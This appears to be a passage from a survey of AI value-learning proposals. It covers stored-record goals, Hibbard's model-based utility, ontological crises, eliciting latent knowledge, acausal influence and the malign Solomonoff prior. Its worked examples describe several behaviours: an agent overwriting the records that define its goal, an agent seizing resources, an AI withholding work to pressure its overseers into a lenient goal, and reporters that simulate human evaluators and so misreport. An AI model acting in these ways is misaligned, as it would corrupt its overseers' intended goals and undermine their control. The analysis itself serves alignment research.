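The simulated people might also matter morally. An AI that estimated their answers in enough detail might create minds that can suffer. Leake answers that an AI with a good goal would care about what happens in its own computations as much as about anything else in the world. But this would protect the simulated people only once the AI had learned enough about its goal to know that it should care about them.

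### Reasoning about a computation nobody can run

An AI can't be guided by a definition that it can't connect to anything it knows. One critic of Christiano's proposal illustrated this by imagining replacing the brain data in the definition with a hash long enough to identify them uniquely, plus an instruction to search through all possible data for a match. $U$ would be mathematically unchanged, and people who knew where the hash came from could still say that $U$ probably disapproves of torture. But an AI that had only the definition and couldn't reverse the hash would have no way to reach that conclusion. The critic suspected that raw brain scans would be nearly as opaque to an AI with realistic computing power.

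Christiano suggested that, because people are good at predicting each other, the AI could copy their methods or ask them. The critic wondered what it would ask, given that nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" formally. The AI would already need to have realised that the long string in its definition describes a person, and that the people around it know about such things.

If the AI works this out slowly, it may do harm in the meantime. It might conclude that it needs far more computing power to learn its own goal, and take over the world's resources to get it. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* observes that designs of this kind seem to need superhuman power before they can solve their philosophical problems. The critic with the hash was less worried, because an AI that understood enough to see the value of taking over could probably also see that it should do so without destroying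 anything. This critic thought the greater danger was that the AI would never do anything at all.

Kosoy and Christiano had earlier disagreed about whether anyone could build an agent with such a goal. Kosoy argued that training an agent to pursue a utility function requires a practical way to generate examples of that function, and she saw no reason to expect one when the function is the output of an arbitrary, enormous simulation. Her method was to generate artificial agents with known utility functions, train an AI to infer those functions from the agents' behaviour, and then show it human behaviour. Christiano replied that the artificial agents would have to be as sophisticated as people for what the AI learned to apply to people, and that anyone who could produce such agents would already have built powerful AI.

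He also thought that people show such goals are possible. A person can sincerely try to bring about whatever some long process of reflection would recommend, without being able to predict the recommendation. Until they know more, they can stay alive, gather resources and keep their options open. Kosoy answered that people can pursue only very special goals of this type. For example, their intuition about how likely a mathematical statement is to be true comes from statements with short proofs, and may be worthless for statements without them. Christiano agreed that there was no obvious way to train an agent to pursue an abstract goal. He thought that defining values this way should be at best a backup in case methods that give an AI more direct feedback fail.

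## Locating the defining fact in the agent's model of the world

A definition can guide an agent only if it matches something in the agent's world-model, whether it refers to a note written yesterday or an immense hypothetical calculation. The agent never observes the defining fact directly, but infers it from evidence such as a camera image of the note or someone's description of it. Its world-model therefore needs one variable for the fact and others for the records and sensor readings that are evidence of it. If the model merges them, the agent can change its goal by changing a record.

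### An altered archive

Suppose a town council decides in March whether a vacant site should become a meadow or a car park, and a clerk enters the decision in an archive. In April the council switches on a robot to carry out the decision. The robot thinks the two decisions are equally likely. Building a car park is worth 10 if that is its goal, and building a meadow, which is harder to do, is worth 4 if that is its goal. Building the wrong thing is worth nothing.

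The robot can read the entry and follow it. It could instead feed its camera a false image of the words "car park", or overwrite the entry with those words, without reading it first.

| What the robot's goal refers to | Reads the entry | Feeds its camera a false image | Overwrites the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera image | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| The entry's contents when the robot reads it | 7 | 5 | 10 |
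| What the clerk first wrote | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Reading the entry is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 in every row. If a forgery doesn't change the goal, the robot still has to guess, and its best guess is a car park, worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

If the goal refers to the entry's contents, the robot has no reason to fool its camera, but it still has a reason to alter the archive, because the entry would then contain the new words. If the goal refers to what the clerk first wrote, both kinds of tampering only destroy evidence.

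The last row holds only if the robot's model represents the entry in March and the entry in April separately, along with the storage that normally keeps them the same and the overwriting that makes them differ. If the model has a single variable for "the entry", the phrase "what the clerk first wrote" will pick out that variable, and the robot will value overwriting it at 10, even though the designers chose the right words.

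### Scoring the model instead of the sensors

Ring and Orseau studied agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose its own observations. They argued that an agent whose utility depends on its observations would use the box. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) answers them by making utility depend on the agent's learned model of its environment:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

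Here $h$ is the agent's history, $q$ is its model, and $z$ is a possible sequence of hidden states in that model. During a training period, the agent only learns $q$. It then searches $q$ for whatever matches a specification the designers wrote in advance, and begins to maximise $u$.

One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to watching a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. An agent that watches the switch is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it permanently replaces its view of the switch with an image of its choice, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its sensor alone.

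The agent also has a reason to model the switch separately from the image. When it fakes the image for a step or two and then stops, the old position reappears, so something other than the image must have stored it.

An overwritten archive doesn't help the agent in this way, because the original entry never reappears. A model needs a variable for that entry only if the variable helps predict something observable, such as a second copy or the clerk's recollection. If the entry left no other traces, a learning method that favours short, accurate models may leave the variable out.

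Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. An agent told to keep John Smith healthy has to find John Smith and his health in its model, and the paper assumes that some algorithm can do this. The argument against self-delusion is weaker in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that any error in the model becomes an error in the utility function. Everitt and Hutter showed that basing utility on states doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, since some utility functions reward it directly.

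### Where the evaluation happens

An ordinary reward maximiser may wirehead because its reward comes from a part of the world that it is optimising. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. It came up in his earlier work on "stable pointers to value", where he asked how an agent could aim at people's values without gaining a reason to corrupt its source of information about them.

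The solution to the easy problem is to put the evaluation inside the agent's planning procedure, as in the current-reward-function agents of the rocks-and-diamonds world. Dewey called this design *observation-utility maximisation*. Hibbard proved that an agent of this general type would not rewrite its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing in its environment can read or alter its program.

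The hard problem remains if the function inside the planner refers to whatever people value, because those people are still part of the world the agent is optimising. The robot in the archive example has the same problem if its utility function refers to the entry's current contents. Even if it evaluates every plan internally, without a reward button, it can still conclude that it should overwrite the entry.

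Defining an AI's values by a past fact or a counterfactual is meant to solve the hard problem. The fact or counterfactual is also what Demski calls a *compressed pointer*, a small amount of information that directs an agent to values nobody can write out in full. The agent's world-model has to supply everything the pointer leaves out.

### When the basic concepts change

Even if the agent finds the right variable, it may later adopt a model that doesn't contain that variable. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the agent's new model may not include them at all. An *ontology* is the set of things that exist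 according to a model, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent's goal has no clear meaning in its new ontology.

de Blanc's remedy is to map the states of the new model back to those of the old one. If $U$ scores the old states, the score of a new state $s$ is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U(s'),$$

where $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the map assigns to the old state $s'$. A second map runs in the other direction. A computer search adjusts both maps until each model, translated into the other, predicts the effects of actions and the resulting observations as closely as possible.

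The test case was an agent that believed it was in a corridor of four squares and wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It could tell whether it was at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learned that the corridor had five squares. The best of ten searches produced a map that matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal became the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But if its goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would have given the new middle square a value of about 0.5, which nobody had intended.

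de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The searches also found several different solutions from random starting points. This is a particular concern for an agent whose goal is supposed to be beyond its influence, because the translation is part of what defines the goal. If the agent's choices about what to study affect which translation it ends up with, it may be able to steer its goal even though the defining fact is in the past. de Blanc suggests translating the utility function into every model the agent might adopt before anyone turns it on. That would remove the opportunity, but only if the designers could list all those models.

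### Values that depend on a person's own model

If the defining fact is what someone wanted, that person's world-model matters as well as the agent's. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are functions of *latent variables*, which are things in a person's model that they don't directly observe. People care about trees, cars and each other, which they infer from the light and sound that reach them. They also want other people, including strangers they will never meet, to actually be happy and not just look happy.

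This causes trouble when a variable in someone's model corresponds to nothing in the world. Suppose the councillors chose a meadow because they wanted to please the ghosts of the town's founders. Merely believing that the ghosts were pleased wouldn't satisfy them, but there are no ghosts to please. The robot will be wrong about the world if it uses the councillors' model, but its own model doesn't contain the thing they cared about.

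An AI can't solve this by asking people to rate the results it shows them. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves, but in many other worlds the pictures don't show the killings, so the AI concludes that people mainly want killings kept out of the news. Hibbard's second agent could fail in the same way, because its simulated people rate a visualisation of the future and may never explore the part that would horrify them.

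Demski's less exotic example than ghosts is depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as if it were a single hidden condition. An AI that modelled all those links might be better at treating depression, yet have no variable for the single condition that people want to get rid of. It should not respond to this by convincing them that depression has been cured.

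Wentworth treats the task as translation between two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and would like the AI to fail gracefully when it doesn't. He suggests that the AI should use whichever models track the things people care about, as judged by people's own beliefs about what makes a model accurate. A patient might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize to judge their depression better than they can, and could come to trust an AI in the same way.

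This is harder for someone whose whole morality depends on the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might go on valuing honesty and family, or give up everything they had justified by appeal to the ghosts. They might not trust their first reaction. A record of what they valued beforehand doesn't show which reaction is right, so a designer using one also needs an account of how the person should revise their beliefs.

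### Concepts that two models must share

Some concepts should survive a change of model. Examining one tree helps to predict what other trees will be like, so even an AI with very different concepts has a reason to represent whatever trees have in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a theorem about when this must happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

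- Mediation: once Alice knows the variable, neither part of the world tells her anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

If both conditions hold, any variable that Bob uses to explain the connection between the two parts must contain enough information to determine Alice's variable, because hers is something the two parts share and his must capture everything they share. Without redundancy, this isn't guaranteed, because Bob could use one of the two parts as his variable, and that part might not determine Alice's.

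The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and portions far enough apart have little else in common. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent may therefore find its goal again in quantum physics, even if it can't find the atoms there.

The theorem also allows for some error. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch usually shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias, which explains the connection between the batches, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

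A written entry that exists in several independent copies is a good candidate for a natural latent, since each copy is enough to recover the wording and any copying errors are unrelated. The councillors' private wishes are a much worse candidate, because they may have left only faint and inconsistent traces. The theorem therefore gives more support to definitions that use stored records than to direct learning. Even for stored records, it guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the agent's model, and someone still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell report no experiments of their own, though they cite evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations.

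### What happened and what a person would believe

Suppose the robot's neural network does represent what the clerk wrote. The designers might try to extract this information by training the network to answer questions about the past. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises two possible results, using terms from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report on eliciting latent knowledge. A *direct translator* reports what the network represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they can see.

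Suppose the designers train on 1,000 questions about old archive entries, with answers from people who looked the entries up. If nobody has altered any entries, the direct translator and the human simulator both get all 1,000 answers right, so training doesn't favour either one. They differ only when someone later asks about an altered entry, because the direct translator gives the original words and the human simulator gives the altered ones. If 50 of the training entries had been altered without anyone noticing, the human simulator would still score 1,000 but the direct translator would score 950, so training would favour the wrong network.

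Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove general versions of both results. They consider agents that perform optimally under every change in conditions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour one optimal agent over another *may* produce a simulator. The second theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, or rule out methods that use more than the agent's behaviour, such as inspecting its internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the agent share the same variables, so their results would hold even if ontological crises never occurred.

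Questions about the past are especially awkward here because people can check the answers only through whatever records and memories remain, whereas they can check a forecast by waiting. If the robot takes its goal from a human simulator, the goal becomes whatever people would conclude from the evidence they can see, rather than a past fact, and the robot once again gains by altering those records.

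Researchers have had some success with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Mallen and Belrose in which probes recovered correct answers from models that gave wrong ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained with limited supervision generalise reasonably well.

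However, a probe can find only what the network treats as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims in language models, through prompts or by training on synthetic documents. On standard probes, the implanted claims looked more like known truths than known falsehoods. Larger models held them at least as deeply as smaller ones. A network that learned its history from a doctored archive would probably report the doctored version and still pass a truth probe.

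*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines how well models can state their own beliefs. The researchers used many responses to infer a model's underlying belief about each case, then tested how much of that belief's predictive power they could recover from a single stated probability. They recovered over 90% for the best models and significantly less for weak ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to ask a capable model what it believes, but it doesn't show whether a belief about the past came from an original record or an altered one.

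*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead has developers train a model under oversight of varying quality and tell it how good the oversight is. When they deploy the model, they ask for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want. This depends on the model extrapolating correctly to better oversight than it has ever had.

The table compares what the main proposals require of the agent's world-model.

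| Proposal | Defining fact | What the world-model must represent | What the agent must compute | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored record | What someone wrote before the agent started | The original, separately from its present state and from sensor readings | The most likely original, given the surviving traces | Taking the present record for the original |
| Hibbard's two stages | How people at the end of the first stage would rate a future | Those people, in enough detail to predict their reactions | Each person's rating of each possible future | People overlook what they would have objected to |
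| Direct learning and assistance games | A reward function fixed before the agent acts | How people's wants lead to their behaviour | The probability of each reward function, given the behaviour | A wrong model of human error |
| Preferences visible in the world | What people wanted while they shaped their surroundings | How the environment works and which features matter | The probability of every past that leads to the present state | No evidence about things people had no reason to go near |
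| Default policy | What the learning process would have concluded under the default | How the agent's behaviour affects people, and the background conditions that both courses of events share | What would have happened, given what did happen | Several models fit the data but imply different counterfactuals |
| Counterfactual oracle | The outcome when nobody reads the answer | How events unfold without the answer | The expected outcome, given an erasure | Forecasting a world in which people have read an answer |
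| Christiano's 2012 definition | The number a modelled person would enter after unlimited reflection | That the data in the definition describe a person, and how that person would reason | An estimate of a calculation that nobody can run | Failing to connect the definition to anything familiar |
| Christiano's 2021 delegation | What people in possible futures would say they want | Those people, their circumstances and their chain of successors | The opinion of the last person in the chain | People misreport to protect their own future |
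| QACI | What a user would have answered to a different question | Where the stored question occurs in the universe, and the day that follows | A weighted search for the question, then the hypothetical answer | Picking out the wrong data or the wrong answer |
| PreDCA | The utility function of the user who could have prevented the AI from running | Which programs the universe runs, and which of them could have prevented the AI | The utility function that makes the user's policy look most skilful for its complexity | Choosing the wrong person, or the wrong part of their mind |

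## Whether an agent can influence a fact it cannot cause

Nothing a robot does in April can cause a town council to have decided differently in March. But the robot's choice may be evidence about that decision, for example if the council based it on a forecast of what the robot would do. This kind of dependence, which arises from prediction or correlation without physical causation, is called *acausal influence*. Whether it gives the agent a motive depends on how the agent compares its options, and philosophers disagree about how it should do so.

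### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time sets out two boxes. The small one contains $1,000. The large one contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the chooser decides.

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they would bring about. The choice can't change what is in the large box, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the large one. *Evidential decision theory* ranks each action by the outcome the chooser should expect after learning that they took it. Someone who takes only the large box should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both should expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential reasoner takes only the large box.

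*Updateless decision theory* ranks whole policies by how good they would have looked before any observations. It also recommends taking only the large box here, but it differs from the evidential theory if the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only for people who would leave the small one behind on seeing the million. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, because it has nothing more to learn about the large one. The predictor expects this and usually leaves the large box empty. An updateless reasoner who sees the million still leaves the small box behind, because agents with that policy usually find the large box full.

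A goal defined by a past fact resembles the contents of the large box in Newcomb's problem. The agent can't change the fact, but some choices may be stronger evidence than others that the fact is favorable.

### The step that assumes independence

The proof that uninfluenceable learning is unriggable depends on the agent's future beliefs about the environment averaging out to its present ones. In general, the average is

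$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \pi, \xi) = P(\mu \mid h_m, \pi, \xi),$$

with the policy $\pi$ still on the right-hand side. Armstrong and colleagues can leave it out because their prior $\xi$ gives each environment a probability that doesn't depend on the policy. Their causal graphs draw the policy and the environment as separate starting points, with no arrow between them and no common cause.

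If the agent's policy is evidence about the environment, the expected probability of a reward function $R$ becomes

$$\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \pi, \xi),$$

which can differ from one policy to another. Each environment still has its own fixed reward function, so the goal is still a fact that the agent can't cause. A causal reasoner restores the independence by holding its beliefs about $\mu$ fixed while it compares policies, but an evidential reasoner does not.

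*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Its designers and anyone who predicts its behaviour are also part of that world, and they are among the most likely sources of a correlation between its choices and its goal.

### Good news about the goal

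The numbers in this example are invented. The council's robot will read the archived decision and build either a car park or a meadow, as the decision specifies. A car park is worth 10 if that is the robot's goal, and a meadow is worth 4 if that is its goal. Before reading the decision, the robot must choose between clearing the ground and surveying it. Clearing reduces the value by 1 under either goal. The robot's programmers share the council's tastes, and programmers who like car parks tend to make robots that clear the ground first.

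| First move | Score if the goal is a car park | Score if the goal is a meadow | Chance of a car park, given this move | Expected score, given this move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the ground | 9 | 3 | 80% | 7.8 |
| Surveys the ground | 10 | 4 | 20% | 5.2 |

Surveying scores one point more whatever the council decided, so a causal reasoner surveys. An evidential reasoner clears the ground because doing so is evidence that its goal is a favorable one. It loses a point under both candidate functions, just as the child did when it accepted a penalty to ask its mother for career advice. An agent that learns by an unriggable process is never supposed to accept such a loss, but the proof assumes that the agent's policy provides no evidence about the environment.

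The correlation may disappear if the robot knows itself well enough. Suppose it reads its own code and finds signs that its programmer likes car parks. It is now 80% sure that its goal is a car park, and its first move gives it no further evidence about the goal. Clearing is still worth 7.8, but surveying is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so it surveys. Philosophers call this reply the "tickle defence".

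Self-knowledge helps the robot less if the council simulated it before deciding and let the result guide the decision. The simulation then tracks the robot's final choice, including any change of mind after reading its code. With the same probabilities, the evidential robot goes back to clearing the ground. It would survey if it had already read the archived decision, since its move could then give it no further evidence about the decision, but it has a reason not to read the decision first. Its expected score is 5.2 if the council foresaw that it would read and then survey, compared with 7.8 if it clears the ground without reading. An updateless robot clears the ground whether or not it has read the decision.

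A causal robot also has a reason to clear the ground if it thinks it may be the simulated copy. For that copy, the council's decision lies in the future, and clearing the ground would raise the probability of a car park from 20% to 80%. This is worth 0.6 × (10 − 4) = 3.6. If the robot is the real one, clearing the ground loses 1. The causal robot therefore clears the ground if it thinks the chance that it is the copy is above 1 / 4.6, or about 22%.

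Determinism also poses a problem for the causal view. In a deterministic world, the state of the world in March and the laws of nature together settle what the robot does in April, so the robot can't suppose that it acts differently while holding both fixed. Adam Elga used this to pose a dilemma for causal decision theory. Melissa Fusco replies by treating the laws as predictors, which makes the case resemble Newcomb's problem. The dispute remains open, but it concerns unusual bets more than ordinary records of what people wanted.

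### Dai and Nesov on Christiano's proposal

In Christiano's 2012 definition, a hypothetical person deliberates at an unlimited computer and then enters a number, which is the AI's utility. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, the originator of updateless decision theory, suggested that the AI might use "acausal control" to make that person produce a definition that was easy to maximise. On further thought, he considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the person was supposed to produce.

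Vladimir Nesov replied that the AI has no control over the deliberation if the deliberation takes no input from it. He compared this to keeping a dangerous AI in a box, but in reverse, since the people inside the calculation must keep the AI out by taking no input and producing their result blindly. He didn't regard running a copy of the AI inside the simulation as a new problem, because it would be dangerous for the same reasons as running any other unfriendly AI there.

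Christiano answered that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that was how they would control it. Nesov then said that the AI is supposed to influence its utility, since otherwise it would have no reason to act well, but that it must not influence the researchers who decide what that utility depends on.

Dai suggested that Christiano saw this distinction as only a safety rule, not as fundamental. On this reading, the researchers might drop the rule when they understood enough theory. They might want to partially simulate the AI, or work out what it would do under each definition they were considering, before choosing one.

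### Whether the deliberators can ignore the AI

The original design makes complete isolation impossible, because the person has to find out what the AI does in order to reward good behaviour. A designer could instead split the work into two stages. First, the deliberators write a function that scores actions, without thinking about the AI. A fixed calculation then applies that function to whatever the AI does.

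In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano proposed using idealised reflection to score actions directly, rather than scoring possible worlds. The reflection would also settle what "given that I do this" means, so nobody would have to choose a decision theory in advance. But the deliberators would need to know what each action leads to, including what the AI will do next. If the action is to launch a successor program, for instance, they couldn't score it without a model of that program.

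Modelling the AI is harmless as long as it affects only the deliberators' predictions. It becomes dangerous if they change their standards to suit the AI they expect. Suppose they can write a strict definition or a lenient one, and an AI that does its best will score 5 under the strict definition and 9 under the lenient one. The deliberators prefer the strict definition, but they would rather have a lenient one that the AI pursues than a strict one that it ignores.

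An AI might therefore adopt the policy of doing nothing if the definition is strict, which would score 0. If the deliberators foresee this with probability $d$, and write the lenient definition when they do, the policy's expected score is $9d$. This is better than 5 if $d$ is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. An updateless AI would then adopt the policy, but a causal AI would not, because its refusal would come too late to affect anyone. An evidential AI that had already worked out that the definition was strict would also do the job.

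Isolation therefore doesn't have to be perfect. Deliberators who can only guess at the AI's policy are hard to pressure. The QACI user has only a day and an ordinary computer, so they are harder to pressure than Christiano's deliberators, who could run the AI exactly. That ability brings $d$ close to 1. Christiano's deliberators could still protect themselves by resolving to write the strict definition whatever they foresaw, and the AI would then gain nothing by refusing to work. But the AI's designers can't enforce this resolution, because they choose only the person and the starting conditions.

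Leaving decision theory to the deliberators doesn't remove the problem either, because the AI must still estimate the score they would give an action. It could estimate what score they would give the action, or what score they would give it *if the AI chose it*. The correlation can affect the second estimate. Christiano conceded that a successful AI might not work by scoring each action separately, and he thought this was the best reason to study decision theory before building one.

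### Simulators in the universal prior

Even if the agent cannot influence the defining fact, someone else may be able to influence what the agent believes about it. This possibility arises from the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, which assigns weight to every program that could have produced the agent's observations. The weight halves for each extra bit of program length, but does not depend on how long the program takes to run. The definitions by Christiano and Hibbard use related rules to select a model of a brain or a world.

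Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior may be "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail:

1. Some very short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them.
2. If these beings discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their universe has a noticeable weight in the universal prior.
3. They look for other universes in which someone relies on the prior to make important decisions, and predict the data that person will see.
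4. They arrange for some simple, easily located part of their own universe to display those predictions. A program that simulates their universe and reads off that part will then predict the person's data correctly.
5. At an important moment, they change the prediction to influence the decision.

The betrayal in the last step doesn't make the program longer, because it follows from what the simulated beings want and needs no extra code.

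Xu guesses that specifying such a universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes. That is small compared with the observations that identify an important decision made with a universal prior, which probably contain at least a megabyte of information. The simulators can also ignore most of the worlds that an honest program has to allow for. Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes might use a version of the prior that suits them, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to interest them. By concentrating on those cases, they could raise the weight of their predictions by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

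Suppose the hostile program is 20 bits longer than the honest one. It would then have about a millionth of the honest program's weight and would hardly matter. If it also had a 30-bit advantage, it would have about a thousand times the honest program's weight. The argument therefore depends on quantities that nobody knows how to measure.

These simulators could corrupt Christiano's 2012 definition itself. A hostile program could reproduce all the brain data and differ from the real person only once the imaginary terminal appears. Because the deliberation never takes place, no observation can expose the substitution. The 2012 discussion also raised the related worry that an AI using a universal prior might conclude that it was in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives.

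### How serious the threat is

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would probably favour programs that run quickly, and a program that must simulate a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is slow. On this view, the beings could influence the universal prior but couldn't understand its users well enough to exploit it, and they couldn't influence the users of a faster prior, whom they could understand.

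A commenter replied that manipulating a process doesn't require running all of it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust without cloning the government and the other nine. nostalgebraist answered that the idealised case might mislead, just as a model of airflow misleads if it leaves out the layer of air next to a wing, which is thin but changes how the whole wing behaves.

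Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because the universal prior doesn't account for the fact that it is running on a computer inside the world. It therefore assigns data from a decision-maker's camera no higher probability than data from inside a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers don't have this limitation. But they would have to evolve fairly early in a simple universe, have enormous computing power and care about worlds they can never visit. Important moments also have to be rare if they are simple to describe, so an agent that kept seeing them pass without interference would gradually stop expecting simulators to interfere. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

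Removing the universal prior might not be enough. Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem depends little on that prior and also arises from a more general argument. Any capable AI with good reason to think others are simulating it may conclude that it is probably in one of their simulations.

Such an AI might still behave well if it already knew its utility function. Suppose it thinks there is a 99% chance that it is in a simulation where its action is worth 1, and a 1% chance that it is in the real world, where the right action is worth 1,000. The real world contributes 10 to its expected utility and the simulation contributes 0.99, so it chooses the action that is right in the real world. An AI that is still learning its goal can't rely on this reasoning. As a comment on *Some problems with making induction benign,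 and approaches to them* points out, in inverse reinforcement learning anyone who can corrupt the AI's predictions about its human teacher can also corrupt the utility function it infers.

### Proposed remedies

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers several ways to protect the prior. The first is to build into the agent's prior the fact that it is running in a physical world, which would remove the simulators' advantage. But a civilisation could respond by running many such agents on the same data. It could even set up real planets as "zoos" and interfere with the people on them, so the agent couldn't dismiss these planets as simulations.

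The agent could give more weight to places where its decisions have larger effects, since an ordinary Earth would influence more of the universe than a zoo would. But the agent would then need a measure of importance before it has learned anything, which comes close to assuming the answer if the agent is meant to learn what matters. Simulators could also exploit errors in the measure.

A penalty on running time might rule out programs that contain whole universes. According to the post, this may not work, because a hostile program might reason about its universe in a short, efficient way without simulating it. A commenter objected that the program would still have to work out what the simulators wanted to show. The post also reports Christiano's view that neural networks that never reuse their parameters are probably safe, because each step of computation needs its own parameters.

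A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to limit both the length and the running time of the programs. The total error of such a predictor has a known upper bound, which depends on the length of the best program within the limits. Another commenter replied that a bound on total error doesn't prevent a single mistake at the worst possible time. This matters especially for an agent with a counterfactual goal, which may need only one prediction of what people would have said and can never check it.

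Another idea is for the agent to rely on its teacher's behaviour only where its hypotheses agree. A hostile hypothesis loses weight whenever the agent finds one of its predictions to be false, so it has to match the correct one most of the time. If the agent heavily discounts the periods on which they disagree, it may still learn what the teacher is trying to achieve in the near future. This would give it useful short-term goals, but not the teacher's ultimate values.

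The agent's decision theory might also help, because simulators have no reason to simulate an agent that never gives them what they want. But in the debate under Wyeth's post, a critic objected that hostile hypotheses look to the agent like ordinary beliefs about the consequences of its actions, and that the agent needs such beliefs to make any decision. Supporters propose that the agent evaluate a policy by assuming that simulators respond to it, but they concede that nobody has formalised this reasoning.

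### Which proposals are exposed

A causal agent has no reason to try to influence a defining fact it cannot cause, unless it thinks it may be a simulation that someone is running of it. An evidential agent can have such a reason until it learns the fact, and an updateless agent may still have one afterwards.

Defining the goal by what would have happened under a default policy doesn't remove this exposure. Suppose a robot's owner predicted on Sunday how it would behave, and the robot's goal is the note she would have written on Monday if the robot had never been switched on. She makes the prediction in both the real and hypothetical cases, so it can influence the hypothetical note as well as the real one.

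Hostile hypotheses can mislead an agent under any of the three decision theories. An updateless agent might avoid some threats by refusing to respond to simulators, but this helps only when the simulators have corrupted its beliefs about the world. If they have corrupted the calculation that defines its goal, even an agent with a perfect decision theory would pursue the wrong goal.

| Proposal | How the goal could depend on the agent's choice | Where hostile hypotheses could enter |
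|---|---|---|
| Stored record | The writer forecast the agent's behaviour | Beliefs about what the record originally contained |
| Hibbard's two stages | People's earlier selves rate futures with the second agent's behaviour in mind | The single program chosen as the world-model |
| Direct learning and assistance games | People's wants helped shape the agent's program, or took its expected behaviour into account | Predictions about the person whose behaviour is the evidence |
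| Default policy | People in the hypothetical case act on an earlier forecast of the agent | Beliefs about what would have happened, which nobody can check |
| Counterfactual oracle | People guess the unread answer and act on the guess | Forecasts of outcomes, although erasures expose some errors |
| Christiano's 2012 definition | The deliberators simulate the AI on an unlimited computer | The brain model in the definition, as well as the AI's beliefs |
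| QACI | The user reasons about the AI when writing the answer | The weights given to possible universes and to locations of the question |
| PreDCA | The user helped design the AI and can partly foresee its behaviour | Beliefs about who made the AI, although the protocol tries to reject deceptive ones |

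## Later correction and changing values

If designers define an AI's goal so that the AI cannot influence it, they may also be unable to change it later. Armstrong and colleagues concede at the end of their paper that a learning process "will almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal beforehand. Even if the process is only "ask a parent", they have to define "asking" and "parent" well enough for the agent to recognise both.

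### Why corrections make a process riggable

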